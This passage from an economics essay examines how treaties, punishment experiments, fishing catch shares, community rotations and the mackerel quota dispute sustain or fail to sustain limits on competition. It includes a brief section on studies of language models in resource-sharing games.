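| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 200,000 |

Three of the ten countries sign. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so any member of a group of four would gain by leaving. The seven countries that don't sign do better than the three that do. The agreement raises the combined payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12% of the possible gain.

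The small number of signatories depends partly on the shape of the costs and benefits. Other formulas in the same report give anything from no signatories to all of them. But Barrett found that with many countries, a large coalition forms only if full cooperation would be barely better than no agreement.

The simpler model from the previous subsection shows why. When a country holds back, each of the ten countries again gains 1, but the loss to the country holding back now varies.

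| Cost of holding back | Countries that sign | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 70 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a cost of 3, four members would all stay in the agreement. Each gains 1, and if one left, the other three would only break even by carrying on, so they would stop and the leaver would lose its gain too. In a group of five, one would leave, because the other four would still profit from carrying on and the leaver would get 4 for nothing instead of the 2 it gains as a member. The agreement therefore holds only if every member is indispensable, and all ten are indispensable only when they barely gain from it. In Barrett's most extreme example, 150 countries each pay 149 to receive 150.

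### What would keep more countries in

Whether an agreement holds depends heavily on what the other members do when one country leaves. Some models assume that the whole agreement collapses. In the pollution example, a country leaving the group of ten would then get 3,800 instead of 32,600, so none would leave. But the remaining nine could still earn 16,600 each by continuing without it, so punishing the country that left would mean giving up an agreement that still benefits them.

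An exit cost would also help. In the same example, a member of the full group gains 12,600 by leaving, so any exit cost above that would keep it in. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an exit cost can produce a larger stable coalition. It also notes that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. A country that can leave a treaty can probably also refuse to pay an exit fee, unless the other members already hold the money.

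Carraro and Siniscalco show that members can pay others to join, and that this can bring in every country if some commit to cooperating. Such a commitment is difficult to make, and Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, raises a similar objection to models that get larger coalitions by letting members move first. It is unclear how members could commit to moving first, or why a country would lose this advantage as soon as it left.

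Differences between countries may also allow larger coalitions with greater benefits, according to work cited in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies these ideas to debris in orbit. But in a model that Grabisch and colleagues describe, a large group is stable only if it includes countries that suffer little from pollution and contribute little to reducing it, so their joining hardly lowers emissions.

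Heitzig reaches a more hopeful result by allowing binding agreements, unlimited payments between members and treaties nested inside other treaties. Once everyone has joined a global agreement in this model, it lasts, whatever the discount factor, because the members share the gain from the final step so that each is better off than just before it. Reaching a global agreement is less certain, since a country that does well out of a smaller one may refuse to sign. Although patience helps to keep an agreement going, it can also hinder making one, because very patient countries lose little by waiting and can hold out for a better share.

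The remedy Barrett takes most seriously is linking the agreement to trade. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, restricts trade between members and non-members, and he credits the threat of these restrictions with stopping countries from staying out. William Nordhaus has since proposed tariffs on countries that stay out of a climate agreement. The ozone campaign, which Assadi treats as a sign that states can coordinate, was an unusually easy case. By Barrett's account, the benefits were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one.

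### Populations that do not look ahead

In the models so far, players understand the threat of punishment and decide whether to risk it, but selection can work without such decisions. In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it, players who earn more points reproduce faster. Threats can't deter a rare variant that always defects, so the limit on competition survives only if punishment actually reduces the number of offspring the variant leaves.

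The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can also represent numbers of offspring, with δ as the chance that the same pair meets again. At δ = 0.9, two Grim players average 30 offspring each over their time together. A defector paired with a Grim player averages 14, so a few defectors in a population of Grim players soon disappear.

The model can also include a trusting type that always holds back and never retaliates. Among Grim players it also averages 30, so selection does not stop its share from drifting upwards by chance. A defector that meets a trusting partner averages 50. Once the trusting type makes up more than about 44% of the population, defectors do better than the other types and spread.

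A commenter in *How do we really escape prisoners dilemmas*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that any strategy that is stable under evolution must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A population of Grim players meets that condition at δ = 0.9, but it can still lose the players who punish defection while no one is defecting.

In larger groups, punishing usually puts the punisher at some disadvantage. A party that keeps the rule but leaves the punishing to others is a *second-order free rider*, and selection favours it over parties that punish. A credible threat rarely has to be carried out against parties that choose their behaviour, but mutation or experiment keeps producing new defectors that somebody has to punish, so the disadvantage never goes away. A fast response matters even more than it did for the two rivals. A variant that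 doubles every round and goes unnoticed for five rounds has 32 copies by the time anyone responds, and in a race to settle space the copies might already be out of reach.

### What to look for in real agreements

If these models are roughly right, limits should last longer where the parties can quickly detect and respond to violations. An agreement that survived decades of undetected cheating would be evidence against the models, unless the cheating brought very little gain.

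Agreements should also hold better among a few parties than among many. Davies and Olczak, in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, describe the conventional view that collusion is easier among a few similar firms. But prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. Davies and Olczak warn that this evidence is indirect, because two firms may be able to keep prices high without ever meeting, which leaves nothing to prosecute. The models also assume a fixed set of players, while real agreements face newcomers who never signed and governments that do not feel bound by their predecessors' promises.

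Penalties should work best when they take away something members need and do little harm to the punishers. Loss of access to a large market might meet both conditions. In the models, either punishment is certain or the parties can work out whether it would happen. In practice, a government may have to impose sanctions on its own main supplier, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

Limits that leave few other ways to compete should last longer too. Suppose the two rivals in the first example keep their agreement but start competing in a way it doesn't cover, which lowers each one's payoff from holding back by 1 point a round, to 2. If the other payoffs stay the same, the discount factor has to be at least 0.75 instead of 0.5 for the agreement to hold. If the new rivalry lowers the payoff by 2 points, holding back is no better than open competition, and the agreement won't hold however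 patient the rivals are.

In the model, both rivals also know these numbers, and the numbers don't change. If a new technology raised the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 9, the threshold would again rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A rival that discovered the technology first would have good reason to keep it secret.

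## Laboratory experiments on shared limits and punishment

If people cared only about their own earnings, nobody would pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again. Economists test this with the *public goods game*, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for several players, in which each decides how much to give to a shared project.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with 112 students in Zurich. In each round, four students received 20 tokens each. Every token a student put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. Each student finished the round with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. If one student gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that student got 44 and the others got 24.

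In half of the rounds, the students could also punish each other after seeing what the others had given. A student could assign up to ten points to each of the others, and every point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled the others into new groups every round. The students were anonymous, and even in the fixed groups the other players appeared on screen in a mixed-up order so that nobody could build a reputation.

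| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The students punished each other, and those who gave far less than the rest of their group received the most punishment points. Standard theory predicts zero in every cell, because a selfish player would never use up tokens to punish someone. In the fixed groups, 89% of the students who were punished for giving less than all their tokens gave more in the next round.

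Anger seems to be the main reason people punish free riders. In Fehr and Gächter's (1999) working paper, 33 other students imagined meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group gave about 16. They rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected the others' anger to be 6.3. The threat of punishment can deter people who expect this anger, even if a calculating player would dismiss it.

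Students in the reshuffled groups played ten rounds with punishment and then ten without. Contributions dropped from about 12 tokens as soon as punishment was removed, and eight rounds later they were below 2.

### What was left after paying for punishment

In the first round with punishment, groups earned about 40% less than they did without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and the reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. In the final round, the fixed groups earned about 20% more than without punishment and the reshuffled groups about 10% more.

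Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so if punishing had been free, the fixed groups would have earned about 41% more in the last round than they did without punishment, and the reshuffled groups about 30% more. Compared with the actual gains in the table, this means punishment used up about half of the gain in the fixed groups and two-thirds in the reshuffled ones. Since the reshuffled groups earned less with punishment in eight of the ten rounds, they almost certainly earned less over the whole game than they would have without it.

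One reason for the difference is that the reshuffled groups never settled on a standard for a fair share, which would have left less to punish. In their last round with punishment, contributions ranged from 0 to 20 tokens, and only 14% of students chose the most common amount, 15. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of students gave all 20.

People can also set a standard by talking. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared talk with punishment in groups that drew on a shared resource, much like Hardin's herders. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only fine each other, and some could talk once and then use fines. Groups that could only use fines managed the resource better, but the fines and the fees for imposing them used up more than the groups gained. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines kept about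 nine-tenths of the maximum possible earnings, even after fines and fees were deducted.

Players in those groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could learn each other's records, so punishing could benefit them later. Fehr and Gächter removed these incentives to see whether people would still punish. In some sessions no two students met twice, and the students punished free riders about as heavily as in the other reshuffled groups. The earlier experiment is probably the better guide to real agreements, because states and firms usually know whom they are dealing with and can talk before they start fining each other.

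### Punishing the people who cooperate

Most of the early experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities around the world. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each deduction point took 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher.

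In every city, some students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. This was rare in Boston, but students in Muscat and Athens punished generous players about as hard as free riders. Students contributed less in cities where this kind of punishment was more common (the rank correlation was −0.90). Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

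The table gives average contributions for seven of the cities. Each deduction point destroyed 4 tokens in all, so the last column shows how many points a group could assign over ten rounds before the losses cancelled its gains from higher contributions.

| | Without punishment | With punishment | Points that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 55 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 52 |
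| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 37 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 12 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | no gain |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | no gain |

In Dnipropetrovsk, an average group whose four members assigned more than two punishment points in total over the whole game would have been better off without punishment. In Muscat and Athens, any punishment left the average group worse off.

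Revenge explains some of this. Students did not know who had punished them, but they could guess it was probably someone who had given a lot. Across all the cities, the more students had been punished in one round, the more they punished cooperators in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people resent anyone who makes them look bad by being generous.

Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it cannot show that better courts would have changed how they played. But it is evidence against the idea that private punishment will make up for weak law, since private punishment worked worst where the law was weak. Herrmann and colleagues see it as another reason for modern societies to leave punishment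 to the state.

### Who pays the punisher

Fehr and Gächter's payoffs also show how the second-order free-rider problem arises. Suppose three students give all their tokens and the fourth gives none. The fourth earns 44 instead of the 32 each student would earn if all four cooperated. Three punishment points would cut this to 30.8, so free riding would no longer be worthwhile. One student can assign all three points for 4 tokens. If the free rider then cooperates in the next round, each of the other three gains 8 tokens, but the punisher keeps only 4 after paying for the points, while the two who did not punish keep all 8.

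They could share the work by assigning one point each, which would cost each of them only 1 token. *People Prefer Coordinated Punishment in Cooperative Interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) cites prominent theoretical models which suggest that cooperation is particularly likely to thrive when people punish together like this. But if one of the three stays out, the free rider receives only two points, keeps 35.2 tokens and still does better than by cooperating.

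Many students punished despite all this, which suggests that anger can solve the second-order problem for a while. But *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) varied how much punishers paid and how much their targets lost, and found that cooperation survived only when punishers paid little and their targets lost a lot. A government that imposed sanctions on its main supplier would lose a lot itself and do the supplier little harm.

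Participants who punish out of anger also earn less than cooperators who leave the punishing to others. This hardly matters over ten rounds, but an experiment with a fixed set of students cannot show how long punishers would last under selection.

Most modern societies pay a common enforcer, such as a police force, instead of leaving punishment to individuals. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Social Order*, let players choose between punishing free riders in a shared project themselves and paying in advance into a fund that did it for them. Most players chose the fund when it also punished people who gave to the project but not to the fund. They did so even though the fund had to be paid for when everyone cooperated, whereas individual punishment cost nothing unless someone carried it out.

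That condition makes the arrangement stable, because a player who stops paying for the enforcer becomes one of its targets. It also makes a bad enforcer hard to remove, since nobody can safely be the first to stop paying.

### When players can choose their rules

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, and they initially earned less than the others because punishing was expensive. But contributions in the group without sanctions collapsed, and participants moved to the other group. By the end, more than nine in ten were in the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed almost everything and there was little left to punish.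 By then, greater cooperation also brought higher earnings.

Competition between the groups selected the better rule because that rule made its group richer, so the result seems to give only limited support to Alexander's idea that such competition can select for better rules. In a public goods game, cooperation is productive by design, and a group that cooperates fully earns 60% more than one that does not cooperate at all. The experiment is like the university whose staff spend their free Fridays on research. No participant gave up earnings for something they valued more, and the group with sanctions had no rival that could use higher earnings to take its territory. A test of whether a costly value can survive would have to let groups spend tokens on something their members enjoy, while a group that spends nothing grows and can take over the others.

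In Zurich, the computer showed every student exactly what the others had given and took the right number of tokens from anyone they punished. Students couldn't hide their contributions, refuse a fine or use bribery to avoid one. The earlier calculations showed that slow detection alone can make an agreement fail. The students could also compete in only one way, whereas members of a real cartel that fixes prices can still compete by offering extras such as free delivery.

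The stakes were also small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $32 for two hours. In some related experiments on gifts and punishment, people still paid to reward or punish each other when the stakes approached three months' income, so the small sums are not a good reason to dismiss the results. But even those larger stakes were much smaller than the loss of a war or a company.

### Beetles that found another way to compete

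Flour beetles breed quickly, so researchers can study selection in them over many generations. The flour beetles whose cannibalism Alexander describes in *Studies On Slack* came from experiments by the biologist Michael Wade. In *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade started small colonies and counted the adults after 37 days. In one set of colonies, he used the most crowded to found the next generation, and in another he used the least crowded. In a third set he favoured neither, so only competition within each colony mattered.

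The least crowded colonies produced descendants that stayed few in number, in some cases by eating more of their young. More surprisingly, numbers also fell in the colonies that Wade left alone, from about 200 adults to about 50 in five or six generations. Competition within these colonies had made them smaller. The colonies he bred for high numbers stayed much larger, so selection between groups was strong enough to hold back whatever was shrinking the others.

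In the same experiment, a limit on numbers rewarded some beetles for eating the young, while a reward for large colonies protected the young. If this carries over to human rules, it is a reason to reward what people want to protect where they can measure it, because people can often meet a cap on something related in unpleasant ways.

### Language models sharing a lake

Researchers have recently replaced the students with language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the models decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each model takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 and the fishing can continue indefinitely, but if each takes 20, no fish are left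 after the first month.

Most of the models emptied the lake. Even the best one sustained its resource for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped a great deal, as it had for Ostrom's groups, and the models overfished more without it.

But the models often failed for a different reason from the one game theory describes, in which a herder understands that the grass is running out and adds a cow anyway. Piatti and colleagues found that many models could not work out how their catch would affect the stock and the others' behaviour. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way helped substantially.

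In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested whether better reasoning helps language models cooperate, using a game modelled on the choice between groups with and without sanctions. Some ordinary language models cooperated at a high level throughout. OpenAI's o1 series, which was trained to reason at length before answering, cooperated much less and often free rode. Better reasoning may also make it easier to work out that a player can gain by free riding.

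Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, and their makers train them differently, so neither result is a reliable guide to how current models would behave. Current models could probably do the fishing arithmetic that many of the models in GovSim failed at. Whether they would then limit their catch may depend as much on their instructions as on their ability. Telling a model to maximise its own catch gives it the preferences of Carlsmith's locusts, and talking to the other four will help only if the model expects to catch more by keeping an agreement.

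## Fishing quotas and catch shares

Fishing fleets face much the same choice as the language models in GovSim, and governments have spent more than a century trying to limit how much the fleets catch. In 2025, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization judged 35.5% of the 2,570 fish stocks it had assessed to be overfished. But some limits have worked well for decades. Countries adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare fisheries with and without them.

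### Why open access leaves no profit

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent is what remains of a boat's revenue after subtracting fuel, upkeep and the wages its crew could earn elsewhere. If nobody owns the fish and anyone can catch them, any rent attracts more boats until none is left.

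Suppose a boat costs 20 a year to run, and each boat's yearly catch is worth 100 minus the number of boats.

| Boats | Value of each boat's catch | Value of total catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 |

The fishery makes the most profit with 40 boats. A 41st boat would earn its owner a profit of 39 and reduce the profit of each of the other 40 by 1. It joins because its owner gains, and the next 38 join for the same reason. At 80 boats, the fleet has doubled, but it lands less fish and makes no profit. With 40 boats it would have made 1,600, slack that the owners might have spent on safer boats or more days at home.

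In the table, the fleet catches the most fish with 50 boats but makes the most money with 40. According to *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics*, a history of Gordon's model, one of Gordon's conclusions was that fishers would maximise the rent by aiming for profit instead of the size of the catch.

Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Gordon made the argument 14 years before Hardin's essay on the commons, which does not mention him. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, in *Choices*, objects that Gordon assumed fish stay on particular grounds, which few do, and that economists ignored his warning that the model did not fit most fisheries. It also rejects later economists' conclusion that privatising the fish was the only cure.

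In the 1970s, the economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop made a related objection, that common ownership need not mean that anyone can join. People have owned pastures and fishing grounds in common since prehistory, and many groups of owners had rules about who could use them and how. In Gordon's account, boats ruin the fishery because there are no such rules.

### How a catch limit starts a race

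Limiting the total catch and closing the season once the fleet reaches the limit can save the fish, but it does little for the people catching them.

A limit on a fleet's total catch still lets boats compete on how fast they fish. If 100 boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and each catches a tonne a day, the season lasts ten days and each boat gets 10 tonnes. An owner who buys an engine that doubles the daily catch will get almost 20. If all 100 owners buy one, the season lasts five days and each boat gets 10 tonnes again, but every owner has an engine to pay for.

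Real fleets also race for fish. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes owners who overspend on bigger boats and more horsepower, and crews who take more risks in an already dangerous job. The whole catch arrives at once, so the price drops and fish that could have been sold fresh is frozen or canned. The paper adds that limiting the total catch does not remove the incentive to race and can make the racing worse.

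The best-known example is the Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska. By the early 1990s, its season on the main grounds had shrunk to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each, and crews fished through the night whatever the weather. In 1995, the US government gave each vessel owner a *catch share*, a secure right to a fixed part of the total permitted catch, and the season grew to about eight months. An owner with a right to 10 tonnes gets 10 tonnes however powerful the boat's engine is, and can stay in port during a storm without losing any fish.

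A single before-and-after comparison can mislead, because something else may have changed in the same year, but individual halibut quotas began at different times in two places. Canada introduced them in British Columbia in 1991, and the season there went from six days to more than two hundred. Alaskan boats, fishing the same wider stock, raced for four more years and stopped only when they got quotas too. It is hard to think of anything other than the quotas that would explain both changes.

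Although the quotas ended the race to fish, the halibut stock shrank for more than a decade from the late 1990s. This was largely because fewer young fish were surviving and the fish were growing more slowly, which the quotas could not prevent.

### What the larger comparisons found

Halibut might be an unusually good case. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* summarises her 2017 study with Kaczan and Smith, which covered all 39 American catch-share fisheries with monthly data. The researchers matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares at the time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in the two. On average, boats with catch shares took about a month longer to land 80% of the year's catch.

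That is a much smaller change than the one in Alaska. Some of the 39 fisheries already had rules that spread out the season, so their boats were racing less to begin with. The season got shorter in a handful, mostly for cheaper species in fisheries where boats catch several kinds of fish. Crews may have hurried through these species to leave more time for the valuable ones.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, asked whether catch shares also protect the fish. They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had catch shares by the end of that period. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when it landed less than 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and fisheries with catch shares had about half the collapse rate of the others.

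Governments might have given catch shares mainly to fisheries that were already healthy or in well-run places such as Iceland and New Zealand, which could make catch shares look more effective than they were. A simple regression suggested that they cut the chance of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. When Costello and his co-authors matched fisheries by region, genus or species, the difference fell to about 7 points. Each further year with catch shares reduced the chance of collapse by about another half point, which roughly cancelled the yearly rise in collapses among fisheries without them. The researchers calculated that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003.

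This comparison has two problems. The first is that a small catch can result from either depleted stocks or strict regulation. Costello and colleagues agree that measuring the stocks would have been better, but no global database of them existed. The more serious problem is that catch shares divide a total that scientists have worked out, while many of the other fisheries in the comparison had no effective total. The gain might come entirely from the limit rather than from dividing it among the boats.

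Limiting a fleet's total catch may account for much of the reduction in overfishing seen under catch shares. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, looked at 345 stocks. Fleets were overexploiting 41% of the stocks where regulators controlled only fishing effort, such as days at sea, compared with 13% of those with a limit on the fleet's total catch and 9% of those with catch shares. Neither fleet-wide catch limits nor catch shares had a detectable effect on how many fish were in the water, and a stock's region mattered more than any other factor they examined.

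Timothy Essington had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by comparing 15 North American catch-share programmes with similar fisheries before and after the change. Average stock size and fishing pressure mostly changed little. The clearest effect was that catches and other indicators varied less from year to year.

Catch shares seem to protect fish only slightly better than a well-enforced limit on the total catch. Their benefit to crews is much better established, because the limit alone made crews race each other for the catch.

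### Who ends up with the slack

Governments have usually given the first quotas away, in proportion to past catches. In Alaska they went to vessel owners, and the crews who had worked the same 24-hour openings got none. Owners can then sell their quota at a price that reflects the profit it brings. If a quota earns 10,000 a year and interest rates are 5%, a buyer might borrow 200,000 to pay for it and then owe 10,000 a year in interest. The sale gives the first owner the gains from limiting competition, so the buyer may have to work as hard as anyone did before the quotas began in 1995.

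Leasing has a similar effect. Pinkerton and Edwards (2009) found in *The elephant in the room* that by 2006 the holders of British Columbia's halibut quota were leasing out 79% of it. The fees often took more than two-thirds of the catch's sale price, leaving the people on the boats to live on the rest.

Fleets also shrink. The number of boats fishing for halibut off Alaska fell from well over 3,000 in 1994 to about 2,000 the following year. Under Gordon's model, fleets should shrink, since 40 boats earn more than 80, but the model includes no provision for the people on the other 40. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the savings credited to catch shares come from consolidation and may not benefit the whole fishing community. They consider higher prices for fresh fish a fairer test, because those bring more money into the local economy.

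Small ports in particular have lost out. *Fishing rights and small communities* (Carothers, Lew and Sepez, 2010) found that residents of Alaska's smaller fishing communities were more likely than others to sell their halibut quota. Although each sale was voluntary, together the sales could leave a village with boats and a harbour but no right to fish for halibut.

A market in quotas therefore brings back some of the competition that the quotas removed. A man who fishes from a small boat in a remote village because he likes living there probably makes less from each tonne than a large operator, who can offer him more for his quota than he would earn from it. Even if he refuses, his children may sell. Alaska caps how much halibut quota one person can hold, and it requires most newer owners to be aboard when their fish is caught. The Pacific groundfish programme also has rules against the kind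 of consolidation that happened in New England, according to Birkenbach. These rules protect a way of life at some loss of profit, so they come closer to protecting a costly value than the catch share itself does.

### What the limits cost to run

Arnason, Hannesson and Schrank (2000) estimated that governments spent about 3% of the value of landings on managing fisheries in Iceland, about 10% in Norway and between 15% and 25% in Newfoundland. These figures include research and administration as well as patrols. Newfoundland's share was probably so high partly because its cod had collapsed, which reduced the value of its landings. In the United States, the law lets managers recover their costs from catch-share holders, up to 3% of the value of the catch.

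Even Norway's figure of ten per cent looks affordable. In the earlier example, 40 boats landed 2,400, so ten per cent would be 240, or 15% of their profit. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiments, punishment used up half of the gain or more. Unlike the students in those experiments, a state can count fish as they come ashore at a limited number of ports, and it can take away a violator's quota.

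However, counting fish at the dock misses those discarded at sea. A boat with a right to land 10 tonnes earns the most by filling that quota with large, valuable fish, so the crew may throw smaller ones back dead. Stopping this takes observers or cameras on board, which cost more than counting at the dock.

### Taking turns at Alanya

A fishing community can also manage its own limits on fishing, sometimes at almost no cost. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred people fished, mostly in crews of two or three. By the early 1970s, they were fighting over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative spent about ten years working out an alternative by trial and error.

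Every September, the cooperative listed the eligible fishers and all the usable fishing spots, spaced far enough apart that a net at one would not block the fish heading for the next. It left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police. The fishers drew lots for their starting spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day from September to January, and one spot west every day after that, so that everyone had a fair chance at the migrating fish.

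If someone took a good spot out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would find him there that morning, so cheating was detected within hours and without a paid inspector. That fisher had every reason to object because his own day's catch was at stake, and the others would back him because their own turns were coming. The second-order free-rider problem, in which people leave enforcement to others, therefore hardly arose.

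Ostrom used cases like this to identify eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. The group knows the resource's boundaries and who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and most people bound by them can help change them. Monitors are users or answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Members have a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government lets them organise. For a large resource, small groups work within bigger ones.

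Alanya fell short on some of Ostrom's eight conditions, and she rated its arrangement as fragile. The rotation determined where people fished but not how much they caught, and nothing firmly limited how many could join. In the Bay of Izmir and at Bodrum, also in Turkey, she found fisheries where too many boats had eliminated the profits. Ostrom derived her conditions by comparing cases after the fact, so they describe what lasting arrangements have in common but cannot guarantee that a new group that adopts them will last.

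### Mackerel without a referee

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of six coastal states (counting the European Union as one) and into international waters, where Russia also catches them. Each government can control its own boats, but no authority has power over the governments. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) can only advise them on how much they can safely catch.

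The yearly figures in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) show that catches exceeded the top of the advised range by about 18% on average from 2000 to 2008, when there was still an agreed total quota. Iceland, a newcomer to the fishery, increased its catch from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008. Since 2010, governments have set their own quotas without agreeing on a total, and catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average.

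| Year | Advised maximum (tonnes) | Sum of national quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,024,000 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,000 | 864,000 | 838,000 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922,000 | 1,091,000 | 1,032,000 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852,000 | 1,199,000 | 1,083,000 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,047,000 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,057,000 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 | 21% |

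Governments announce their quotas openly, and from 2019 the fleets together caught less than the announced total every year, so hidden cheating can't explain the problem. The states can enforce limits, but they often agree on a total catch without agreeing on how to divide it. For 2027, they accepted the scientific advice on blue whiting and herring without settling the shares, as the Russian trade site Fishnews reported in *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*. From 2027, the UK will require electronic monitoring on boats that fish for mackerel in its waters, which may improve the records but will not settle the dispute over shares.

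ICES estimated the mackerel spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025, below its danger line of 3.07 million, the smallest stock known to have produced plenty of young. ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 77% less than the expected 2025 catch. The EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, to adopt that figure, but most members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice*.

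In December 2025, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK made a deal without the EU and Greenland. Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives the four 79.45% of it, compared with the roughly 71% of the catch they took in 2024. That leaves about 61,000 tonnes for everyone else, although in 2024 Russia caught 85,000 tonnes and the EU nearly 158,000. The deal runs through 2028, after which any of the four can leave with a year's notice. This is roughly the outcome expected from models of coalitions, in which some of the parties agree and the rest remain free to fish.

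The total they chose was the figure that ICES's usual formula gave before a stricter rule for stocks below the danger line lowered it. ICES estimated a 57% chance that the stock would still be below the line in 2027 with the higher catch, and a 50% chance with the lower one. The Pelagic Advisory Council, or PelAC (2026), says the reduction came from a late decision to assume fewer young fish.

The mackerel stock then did better than expected. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that ICES now estimates the stock at 3.2 million tonnes and has doubled its catch advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said this vindicated the states that had set the higher total. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the advice for the same year as an 11% cut. Both reports can be right if the second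 compares the advice with the 2026 catch, which would then be about 397,000 tonnes.

If so, the states caught more than twice what ICES had advised and a third more than the four-party total, but only about half as much as the year before. A weak agreement and an alarming stock assessment seem to have produced considerable restraint. It is much less clear whether that restraint rebuilt the stock. ICES had warned that its forecast depended heavily on guesses about young fish, so a few good spawning years could also explain the recovery. The stock is still well below the 4.12 million tonnes at which ICES would recommend fishing at the full sustainable rate.

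### Punishing those outside the deal

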